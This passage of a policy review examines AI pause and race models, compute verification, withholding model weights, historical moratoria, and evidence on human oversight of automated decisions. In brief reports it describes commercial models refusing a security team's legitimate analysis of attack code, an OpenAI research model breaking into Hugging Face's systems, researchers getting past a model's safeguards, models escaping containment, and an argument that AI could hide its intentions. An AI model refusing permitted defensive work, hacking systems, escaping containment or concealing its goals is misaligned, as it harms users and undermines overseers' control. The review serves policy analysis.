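Here *p* is its chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and *σ* measures uncertainty. A similar formula gives the cost at which a state would halt even while its rival raced. For two equally capable states, the formulas give these thresholds, where a cost of 1 is as bad as a safe win is good:

| | A mutual halt can last if *C* is at least | Each halts whatever the other does if *C* is at least |
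|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Below the first threshold, both states race. Between the two thresholds, each state halts if it trusts the other to halt, and otherwise races. A mutual halt is easier to sustain when losing control would do more harm, the prize is smaller, or there is more uncertainty.

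When rivals are unequal, one can halt while the other keeps racing. By the same formulas, in the winner-takes-all case, a leader with an 88% chance of winning an even contest would halt once *C* reached about 1.4, whatever its rival did. The laggard would keep racing until *C* reached about 3.6, because the leader's halt gives it a rare chance to win.

Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always builds it. A higher *σ* instead makes rushing less helpful. A state racing against an equal rival that has halted has an 82% chance of winning at *σ* = 0.1 and a 68% chance at *σ* = 0.2. They also assume that halting removes all the danger, which makes a halt more attractive than it would be if safety research failed.

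The 15% is their estimate, based on surveys of AI researchers, and the other values are illustrative. They argue that a halt is becoming more likely because concern has grown, citing open letters, polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. Two members of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. The thresholds depend on how bad governments think losing control would be compared with losing the race, and growing concern does not measure that.

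### How long a leader can wait alone

Roussel and colleagues treat the race as a single decision, so their game cannot show how long a halt could last. Li Gan adds time in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which extends the last section's model of safety research to two countries. The follower starts six months behind and advances both by its own research and by copying the leader.

Copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. A leader that stops therefore stays ahead for longer than its original lead. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed,

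*time to catch up = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u*

where *u* is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If copying supplies 80% of its progress, *u* is 4 and catching up takes twice as long as the original lead. In the full model, a six-month lead gives the leader 12 months before the follower overtakes.

The 12-month limit is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project's judgements, then worked out that copying must supply about 81% of the follower's initial progress, a figure not based on any measurement. The lead has some independent support, since Kyle Chan testified to a US House committee that China's best models trail American ones by several months or more.

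The table gives the chance of a global catastrophe in Gan's model. That chance depends greatly on whether the first country to build AI that outperforms top human experts can then end the danger from the other country's programme.

| | First country to finish ends the danger | Other country carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

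If both countries paused for only 12 months, the risk in the first column would be 27%, barely lower than when the leader pauses alone. A mutual pause helps mainly because it can last longer without anyone overtaking the leader.

In this model, some domestic limits are worse than none. If only the leader caps its monthly risk, the chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 97%. If only the leader restricts AI research to older models, it rises to 87%. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, which lets the follower catch up when the technology is most dangerous. The AI Futures Project proposed versions of both rules for the United States.

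### Whether slowing the leader slows its copiers

The AI Futures Project expects that if the leader in AI slows down, its rivals will have less to copy. An essay in Lawfare likewise argues that when a leader speeds up, it often helps its competitors advance too. For example, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.

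Gan's model supports this argument as long as the 81% figure is about right. Once the follower overtakes, it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed. Even if the leader paused for three years and did not respond to being overtaken, it would still finish first. The follower could gain from its temporary lead only by using it while it lasted, for instance in a war.

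The argument fails if the follower does strong research of its own. A follower that had as much computing power as the leader and copied nothing would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. There is good evidence that AI companies learn from one another, but little evidence of how much the others would slow down if the leader did.

A leader can also make copying harder. Halving the rate of copying would extend the 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter would extend it to 13.5. These results give some support to Amodei's requests for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, though Gan does not estimate how well either measure would work.

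### Why a mutual pause gets harder to police

If both countries pause, each still has a reason to cheat. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 from an honest pause, 3.2 from cheating undetected and 1 from an open race. A country that discovers cheating in time goes back to racing. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery in time reaches

*(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1) ≈ 32%*

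Inspectors do not have to catch every follower that cheats, but they have to catch enough of them before they overtake the leader. A follower that cheats from the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. Because chips keep accumulating, one that starts after a year needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. Inspectors therefore have to work harder to achieve the same 32% in less time, and eventually the inspections cost more than the countries gain from the agreement. In the baseline, this happens after 18.9 months.

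The agreement could last almost 32 months if inspections cost half as much, or about 25 months if both countries also did the same amount of safety research and let each other verify it. If inspections cost twice as much, no agreement would be possible. The five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A is much longer than either of these periods.

The dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration. The conclusion that the job gets harder is more robust, because it requires only that computing power grows and that a cheater can use it. An agreement that also limited new chips would slow the process.

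### What governments would have to watch

In Gan's model, inspectors detect cheating at a rate that depends on how much the countries spend. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes what real inspectors would have to track and how each part of their work could fail.

| What to track | What could defeat it | Could governments reverse the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing AI chips | Smuggling, stockpiles, secret military sites | With difficulty |
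| New chips | Factories spreading to more countries | With difficulty |
| What the chips are doing | Tampering with the monitors | Yes |
| Training split across small sites | Better methods for linking distant chips | With difficulty |
| Research on more efficient training | Researchers moving abroad, or AI doing the research | Almost impossible |
| What new models can do | Someone training a dangerous model unnoticed | Almost impossible |
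| Rivals' compliance | Refusal to admit inspectors | Yes |

Improvements in training efficiency are especially hard to deal with. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, training it in the same time would take about 41 chips after five years at the slow rate, or three chips after two years at the fast rate. By then, a limit on large training runs would stop almost nobody from training the model, so a long halt would also have to restrict research.

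A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a handful to run, and its files fit on an ordinary hard drive. A developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove that no copies remained. Barnett therefore wants governments to be able to act before anyone trains such a model.

Governments have some advantages for now, because few factories make advanced chips and most AI computing power is in a small number of large data centres. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of AI catastrophe, urges governments to start tracking chips now because nobody can say when it will be too late. That uncertainty also means nobody can show that time is near.

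### Who waits when one supplier holds back

Leakage also affects models that already exist. Companies can release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) considers who has to wait if one company refuses to release its weights. Well-funded attackers can steal the model, imitate it or find a foreign substitute, but the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software often cannot.

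In the baseline, capable attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43. The share of each group still without one after a year is

*attackers: e^(−0.95) ≈ 39%; defenders: e^(−0.70) ≈ 50%*

Withholding a model delays defenders more than the capable attackers it is mainly meant to stop, unless defenders find substitutes faster than those attackers do. Casual attackers wait longest because they have almost no other way to get such a model. Delaying them can justify withholding it even when hostile governments already have a substitute.

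Commey chose these rates for illustration but cites some real evidence on substitutes. The UK AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months in 2025. But not everyone who can download a model can run it. The Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for its open-weight Kimi K3.

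An incident that month showed how restrictions can obstruct defenders. After an OpenAI research model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's security team asked commercial models to analyse the attack. The models refused because the evidence contained real attack code. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. This is one case, and Commey notes that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how long they delay defenders.

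In the baseline, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model about 1.7 years before releasing it publicly with safeguards. Immediate release with safeguards comes a close second, ahead of withholding the model indefinitely. When Commey varied 13 of the assumptions, indefinite withholding was best in 8% of cases with narrow ranges and 32% with wide ones. It was most often best where casual misuse did the most damage and capable attackers were slow to find substitutes.

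## What earlier pauses and bans did

Governments and scientists have stopped technologies before, including two AI systems that were already in use. Researchers have measured some of the results, whereas models of delay and leakage depend on assumed numbers.

### Italy's ChatGPT order

On 30 March 2023 the president of Italy's data protection authority (Garante Privacy) ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. He used an urgent procedure, and the authority ratified the order nine days later, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The order's legal basis was Article 58 of the GDPR, which lets regulators limit or ban data processing. In response, OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports.

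Italy's data protection authority saw no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train the model behind ChatGPT. In a later decision, it also listed ChatGPT's false statements about people and the lack of any age check, although the service was meant for people over 13 (Garante Privacy, 2024). A security flaw had exposed some users' chat histories ten days before the original order.

On 11 April the authority published its conditions for lifting the order. By 30 April OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, give users and non-users ways to exercise their rights, and settle on a legal basis for the processing, according to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April with an age check and a way for people to object to training on their data. It had until the end of September to add stronger age verification. The authority continued its investigation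 and in late 2024 fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI said it would appeal.

The most quoted estimate of the ban's harm comes from a paper that Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) followed about 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Italians who listed an employer or other organisation became about 50% less likely to release software in the first two working days of the ban. Their other output did not change significantly, and the fall in releases disappeared after two days.

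The replacement paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), reached a very different result. It covered more than 36,000 users over the four working days before and after the ban began, and added Spain to the comparison. It found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Experienced programmers fixed slightly fewer reported problems. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that the ChatGPT of 2023 gave beginners plausible but faulty code, though they cannot rule out that the tool was only a distraction.

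*Beyond Code* (2025) instead finds an immediate 8.7% fall in Italian developers' productivity, and treats this as an underestimate because some developers got around the ban. The studies' findings therefore conflict even on whether losing ChatGPT made programmers more or less productive. They are also weak evidence about the effects of a ban today, because AI now writes far better code.

Many Italians looked for ways around the ban. On the first working day, searches for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, rose by 52 percentage points on Google's scale, and they averaged 21 points above normal over the week. Use of hard-to-detect entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9%. Throughout the ban, programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology.

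In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared the share prices of 228 Italian companies with those of 228 similar ones elsewhere in Europe. Over the four weeks of the ban, Italian firms in information and professional services, which had the most to gain from generative AI, lost about 9% relative to less exposed firms. Smaller and newer firms lost about 7% relative to larger and older ones. The Italian market as a whole did not move significantly.

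A fall of 9% is far too large to be explained by four weeks without ChatGPT alone. If investors discount future profits at 8% a year, one month's profits make up less than 1% of a company's value, so even a firm that earned nothing that April should have lost less than 1%. The share prices also did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban damaged confidence in how Italy would treat AI in future, which would explain both the size of the fall and the lack of recovery. Something else may also have hurt these firms that spring. The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), focuses on financial analysts. Those based in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

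*A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) reports that Jeremy Bertomeu criticised the authority for acting without consulting anyone or weighing costs against benefits. The complaint is only partly fair, because a privacy regulator's job is to enforce legal rights even when the costs exceed the benefits. But the studies of the ban measure its costs and not what people gained in privacy, so they cannot show whether it was worthwhile.

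### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US export-control order of June 2026 didn't last as long as Italy's ban, but it affected users worldwide. On June 9, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber-defenders. The Commerce Department's letter arrived on the evening of June 12, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on June 26, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), legal commentators called the order the first use of export controls on access to a running model, rather than on shipments of chips or transfers of model weights.

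The government cited national security. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no details and that officials supplied only verbal evidence. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it find software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it gave the same tasks to weaker models, including some from competitors. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. If those results are right, the withdrawal did little to stop attackers from using this technique. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its own assessment.

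Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The filter interrupts harmless coding requests more often, and CyberScoop expects it to make Fable 5 harder to use for defence. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and computing power for joint research. Government testers examined both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. It is therefore difficult to tell whether the filter, the promises or the time to talk changed officials' minds. Mythos 5 was still limited to government-approved US organisations when Fable 5 came back, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

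The legal basis is also in doubt. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* analyses the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16. Commerce barred foreigners of every nationality under a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, and did not explain which military uses it feared. The essay also argues that answering a prompt may not export anything, since the user never receives the model. A lawsuit filed on June 23 makes a similar argument.

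Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the American order arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold, and says it is hard to tell whether the motive was safety or hostility to Anthropic. Italy's regulator, by contrast, published what OpenAI had to do and by when. No published study appears to have measured the losses the American order caused. Most users probably lost little, since they had had Fable 5 for only three days and kept Anthropic's older models, but cyber-defenders who had started work with Mythos 5 may have lost more.

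### Matthew Barnett's argument about indefinite pauses

Both AI stops ended within a month, but Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*) argued that a broader, temporary pause could become indefinite. He made this argument in the 2023 debate in which Belrose warned that a pause would backfire. He put the chance of legal restrictions that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end, at between 10% and 50%. Governments could ban the technology outright, keep extending a short pause, or regulate so strictly that nobody builds anything, as he thinks happened to American nuclear power.

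Barnett expects a pause to be extended by default because an AI system might hide its intentions even under close examination. Nobody could then prove that it was safe, so a pause that required proof would never end. Computing power would build up in the meantime, which would make lifting the pause look more dangerous every year. He thinks keeping such a pause in force for decades would probably take a global police state.

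The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed. The 1963 treaty that replaced it still allowed underground tests, which continued for decades. Barnett counts the moratorium as a temporary stop that the treaty made permanent, but these facts make it a weaker example than it looks.

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, reports that David Manheim, who favours a pause, was persuaded that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. Manheim was not persuaded that a policy would last indefinitely once everyone agreed it was irrelevant. Alexander expects any pause to end eventually because it will become possible to train AI on a laptop. He is less sure that a long ban would require a police state, since California has stopped most housebuilding without one.

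### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to insert DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues were alarmed, and in July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause only two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The first kind gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the second put DNA from animal viruses into them. The pause was voluntary, and scientists seem to have observed it.

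The voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and journalists present. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety precautions for experiments they judged riskier, but continued to rule out a few experiments. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, which researchers then had to breed. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, as experiments suggested that the danger was small.

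Nobody has a good estimate of how much harm the pause did, but it was probably little. The biotechnology company Genentech opened in 1976 and produced human insulin in bacteria two years later. The benefits are harder to judge. No known epidemic has come from this research, but that might have been true without the pause. James Watson later regretted signing the letter that called for it.

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT, then extended it for three more months while a panel of residents studied whether to allow them. The panel recommended going ahead with extra safeguards, and the council agreed in early 1977. Cambridge later became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology.

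### Stem cell funding, 2001–2009

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to existing cell lines. He objected to the destruction of embryos, not to any danger from the research. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money, and California's voters approved $3 billion for the field in 2004. President Barack Obama removed the limit in March 2009.

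In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated the effect by tracking how often scientists in the United States and elsewhere built on the field's founding papers, compared with papers in a similar field. American output fell 35–40% below what they would have expected without the limit, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003. The recovery came from researchers at elite universities and from Americans who worked with foreign partners. Scientists at less wealthy institutions had fewer ways around the limit.

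The shortfall is measured in papers, so it does not show how many treatments patients lost or received late. For people who shared Bush's objection, the benefit was that taxpayers did not pay for the destruction of further embryos, which no study of scientific output can value. The restriction ended because voters elected a different president, and no safety research could have ended it.

### Gain-of-function research, 2014–2017

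Some virologists make pathogens more dangerous or more contagious to learn how natural ones might evolve. Critics call this gain-of-function research. In 2011 two teams made a deadly bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In 2014 a series of accidents came to light at American government laboratories, including mishandled anthrax and forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

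The pause initially covered 21 projects, and officials soon exempted 10 of them. It did not apply to research funded with private or foreign money. During the pause, the government's biosecurity advisers held public meetings and commissioned a risk-benefit study more than a thousand pages long. The Department of Health and Human Services lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a special review of risky proposals before funding.

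The pause appears to have worked as intended, but the review it produced was narrow. Over the next five years the department sent only a handful of projects through it, and critics argued that it missed some of the research it was meant to catch. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered another pause while officials wrote a stricter policy. Nobody has convincingly estimated how much harm the first pause did, such as by delaying vaccines, or shown whether it prevented an accident.

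### Germany's reactors, 2011–2023

Germany's case fits Barnett's fear best. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel took the country's seven oldest operating reactors offline for three months. The government asked engineers to review the safety of all German reactors and a separate commission to consider the ethics of nuclear power. The engineers found the plants fairly robust, though some might not withstand a plane crash. The ethics commission recommended closing all of them within a decade. By summer parliament had passed a law to do that, and the seven reactors never restarted. Germany's last three reactors closed in April 2023.

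The moratorium returned Germany to a nuclear phase-out that many voters had long supported. A previous government had passed a phase-out law in 2002, but Merkel had extended the reactors' lives only months before Fukushima. In 2013 a court found that the order to shut the Biblis plant had been unlawful, partly because officials had not heard the operator first, but by then the plant had closed for good.

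In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to model how the grid would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In a 2019 version, they put the annual cost at about $12 billion, including roughly 1,100 additional deaths from air pollution. In the version published in 2022, the estimate was lower, at €3–8 billion a year, but pollution deaths were still the largest part. They estimated that the benefits, a lower risk of accidents and less nuclear waste, were far smaller than the costs. Someone who thinks a German meltdown was much more likely than experts do could still disagree.

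### Which stops lasted, and what people did with the time

Of the six stops, only Germany's led directly to a permanent one. These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, and two are on Barnett's own list of moratoria that ended, so they don't show how often stops fail to become permanent. Local data centre pauses, many of which councils have extended, will provide a larger sample. The six cases suggest that a stop is more likely to last when it has strong support for reasons that new evidence would not change. Many Germans had opposed nuclear power for decades, and they still opposed it after the engineers' reassuring report.

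Barnett's prediction about overly strict regulation may be more relevant to AI. The June 2026 order ended within three weeks, but the government stayed involved in releases. That same month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers at the administration's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the federal framework that followed is voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not make it public. Models have continued to come out, so this is far from a ban, but companies and voters cannot easily contest rules they have not seen.

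The evidence that stops lead to useful preparation is strongest where somebody had to finish a specific task before work could resume. Berg and his colleagues had to agree on precautions, and OpenAI had to meet a published list of demands. During the stem cell restriction, nobody was preparing for anything. But preparation during a stop does not prove that the stop was necessary. Italy's authority let OpenAI resume service before it had added the stronger age checks, which suggests that a deadline and a threatened fine might have achieved much of the same result without a ban. The US government could likewise have asked for a better filter while Fable 5 stayed online. A ban may still have made both companies move faster than a request would have.

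### Why successful prevention leaves little evidence

The costs of these stops are much easier to estimate than the benefits. Researchers can count missing papers or burned coal, but a disaster that a pause prevented never shows up in any data. Suppose that a kind of research has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and that a pause halves it. The chances of three quiet years are

*without the pause: 0.99³ ≈ 97.0%; with it: 0.995³ ≈ 98.5%*

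Three years without a disaster are therefore almost equally likely with or without the pause. A researcher would have to observe about 4,700 years with such a pause and 4,700 without one to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by ordinary statistical standards. People therefore have to judge a pause meant to prevent rare disasters by smaller events, such as laboratory accidents or near misses, or by whether the precautions it produced work in tests. None of the six cases has a good before-and-after count of such events.

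This imbalance can make pauses and bans look worse than they were. It can also help bad ones escape criticism, because officials can credit them with preventing disasters that might not have happened anyway.

### How closely the cases resemble AI

| Stop | Length | What ended it | Resemblance to an AI pause | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | 4 weeks | OpenAI met published conditions | A widely used AI system | One product in one country, with easy workarounds |
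| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Up to 19 days | Government approval | A frontier model and a security risk | Development continued |
| Recombinant DNA | 7 months | Agreement on precautions | Researchers feared their own work | Few laboratories, little commercial pressure |
| Stem cell funding | 7½ years | A new president | Work continued with other money and partners | A moral objection, not a safety risk |
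| Gain-of-function funding | 3 years | A new review process | A small chance of a global disaster | Government paid for much of the research |
| German reactors | 3 months, then permanent | A law closing them | Public fear after an accident | Reactors are large, visible and hard to move |

The two funding restrictions are a poor model for frontier AI, because the leading companies use private money and a government could not stop them by withholding grants. The pause on recombinant DNA research is the most encouraging precedent, but those scientists could test whether their fears were justified by using weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories, whereas AI researchers have already seen models escape the environments meant to contain them.

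Germany's closure of its nuclear reactors did harm mainly because coal replaced them. Similarly, a ban on hiring software does harm if the human screeners who replace it are worse.

The most ambitious AI proposals would require private companies in rival countries to stop developing a profitable technology for years. None of the six earlier pauses and bans achieved this. The recombinant DNA moratorium came closest to a worldwide halt, but it lasted seven months and relied on scientists who mostly knew one another.

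## Whether human reviewers catch machine errors

Unlike a pause, a human oversight mandate relies on a person to correct a machine's errors, but that person can also turn sound decisions into wrong ones. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2% of them, or 200, wrong. A reviewer corrects 30% of the errors but wrongly overturns 2% of the 9,800 sound decisions. The number of errors is then

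*200 − 60 + 196 = 336*

so the review has added 136 errors. If the system got 20% of its decisions wrong, the same reviewer would cut the errors from 2,000 to 1,560.

In general, review reduces the number of errors if

*e × c > (1 − e) × f*

where *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the share of errors the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of sound decisions the reviewer wrongly overturns. The table applies this to the same reviewer. The last column gives the highest *f* at which review would not add errors.

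| Machine's error rate | Errors before review | Errors after review | Highest tolerable *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,560 | 7.5% |
| 6.25% | 625 | 625 | 2% |
| 2% | 200 | 336 | 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 234 | 0.15% |

As a machine improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more sound decisions to overturn by mistake. At an error rate of 0.5%, the reviewer could wrongly overturn only about one sound decision in 660 before review added more errors than it removed. The remaining errors are probably also harder to spot, because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first, so *c*, the share of errors the reviewer catches, may fall as the machine improves.

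Some errors do more harm than others. The reviewer in the first example corrects 60 errors and adds 196, but still reduces total harm if each corrected error would have done more than 3.3 times as much harm as each new one. Under California's law, reviewers see only refusals of medical care, so they cannot wrongly refuse anyone the machine approved, though they can approve treatment that does no good.

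### Evidence from older systems

Most research on human review predates today's language models. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight. Green compared each approach with evidence from experiments and field studies, and concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of them requires. People misjudge how accurate an algorithm is, and when they depart from its advice they usually make the decision worse. In one study, London police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were.

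There are exceptions. Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff overrode many of its errors.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, expressing differences in standard deviations to compare unlike tasks. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The combination did better than people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

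Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. The AI was 73% accurate at both spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. People alone scored 55% on the reviews and 81% on the birds. With the AI's help, they scored 69% on the reviews, worse than the AI alone, and 90% on the birds, better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

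These AI systems are now outdated, but the pattern has held for newer ones. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, and the human checks on the agents' work were small. The studies also vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any single workplace.

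A mandate can therefore look good or bad depending on what would happen without it. AI advice probably helps officials who would otherwise decide everything themselves, but requiring an official to have the last word probably adds errors if a more accurate machine would otherwise decide alone.

### Radiologists, judges and recruiters

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. A hospital system introduced an AI tool for this work in stages from 2019. Radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's alarms in the first year and 12% by the second. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patients' death rates stayed about the same.

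The radiologists may have learned that the alarms were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them properly. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell which, and the rejection rate alone would not settle it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show a clot. Earlier studies of similar tools found that they detect 88% of clots and correctly clear 86% of the other scans. A tool that accurate would raise 88 true alarms and 126 false ones, so radiologists who rejected only 12% of alarms would be accepting most of the false ones. But if the hospital's tool correctly cleared 98% of scans without clots, only 17% of its alarms would be false, and rejecting 12% could be nearly right. An inspector who reads a company's logs has the same problem, because the inspector cannot tell from the number of reversals how many decisions should have been reversed.

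Experiments can directly measure whether reviewers catch machine errors, because the researchers know the right answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. As the review points out, the AI was simulated, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to advice, not how often they would get bad advice at work.

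Judges often err in the other direction, by ignoring the machine. Green reports that judges in several American jurisdictions frequently detained defendants whom a risk-scoring tool had recommended for release. A 2019 study by Alex Albright, which Green cites, examined Kentucky, where the law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Among defendants with moderate scores, judges were more likely to override a recommendation of leniency for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. It is hard to prove that any one override was wrong, since nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released, but the racial gap is harder to defend. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a laboratory version of this task in which seeing a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate and, in some conditions, widened the racial disparity.

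*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes an account of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. Recruiters with high-quality AI put in less effort and made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI or none. The experiment predates today's models, but better AI would presumably give recruiters even more reason to reduce their effort.

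### Whether overseers correct discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested one of the main hopes behind the EU's rules, that a human overseer will stop an AI system from discriminating. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 Italians and Germans add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then trained AI models to predict who would do well, including a "generic" model that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and a "fair" model that had access to neither.

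Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between the applicants in each of 12 pairs. A third of the professionals had no AI advice, a third had the fair model's advice, and a third had the generic model's. Gaudeul and colleagues told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the gender gap disappeared, but they still favoured Germans. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians despite the warning.

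Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a machine's advice. But a small influence in the same direction on every decision was enough to reverse the gender gap.

The experiment was a hard test of fairness, because participants earned more when the people they chose performed well and earned nothing for correcting discrimination. Most would have made more money by always following either model. But real recruiters often have similar incentives. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

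A University of Washington experiment on hiring had a similar result, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants chose three people to interview from five candidates, who included equally qualified people of different races, and their choices mirrored the bias of a simulated AI.

### Doctors and fact-checkers with newer models

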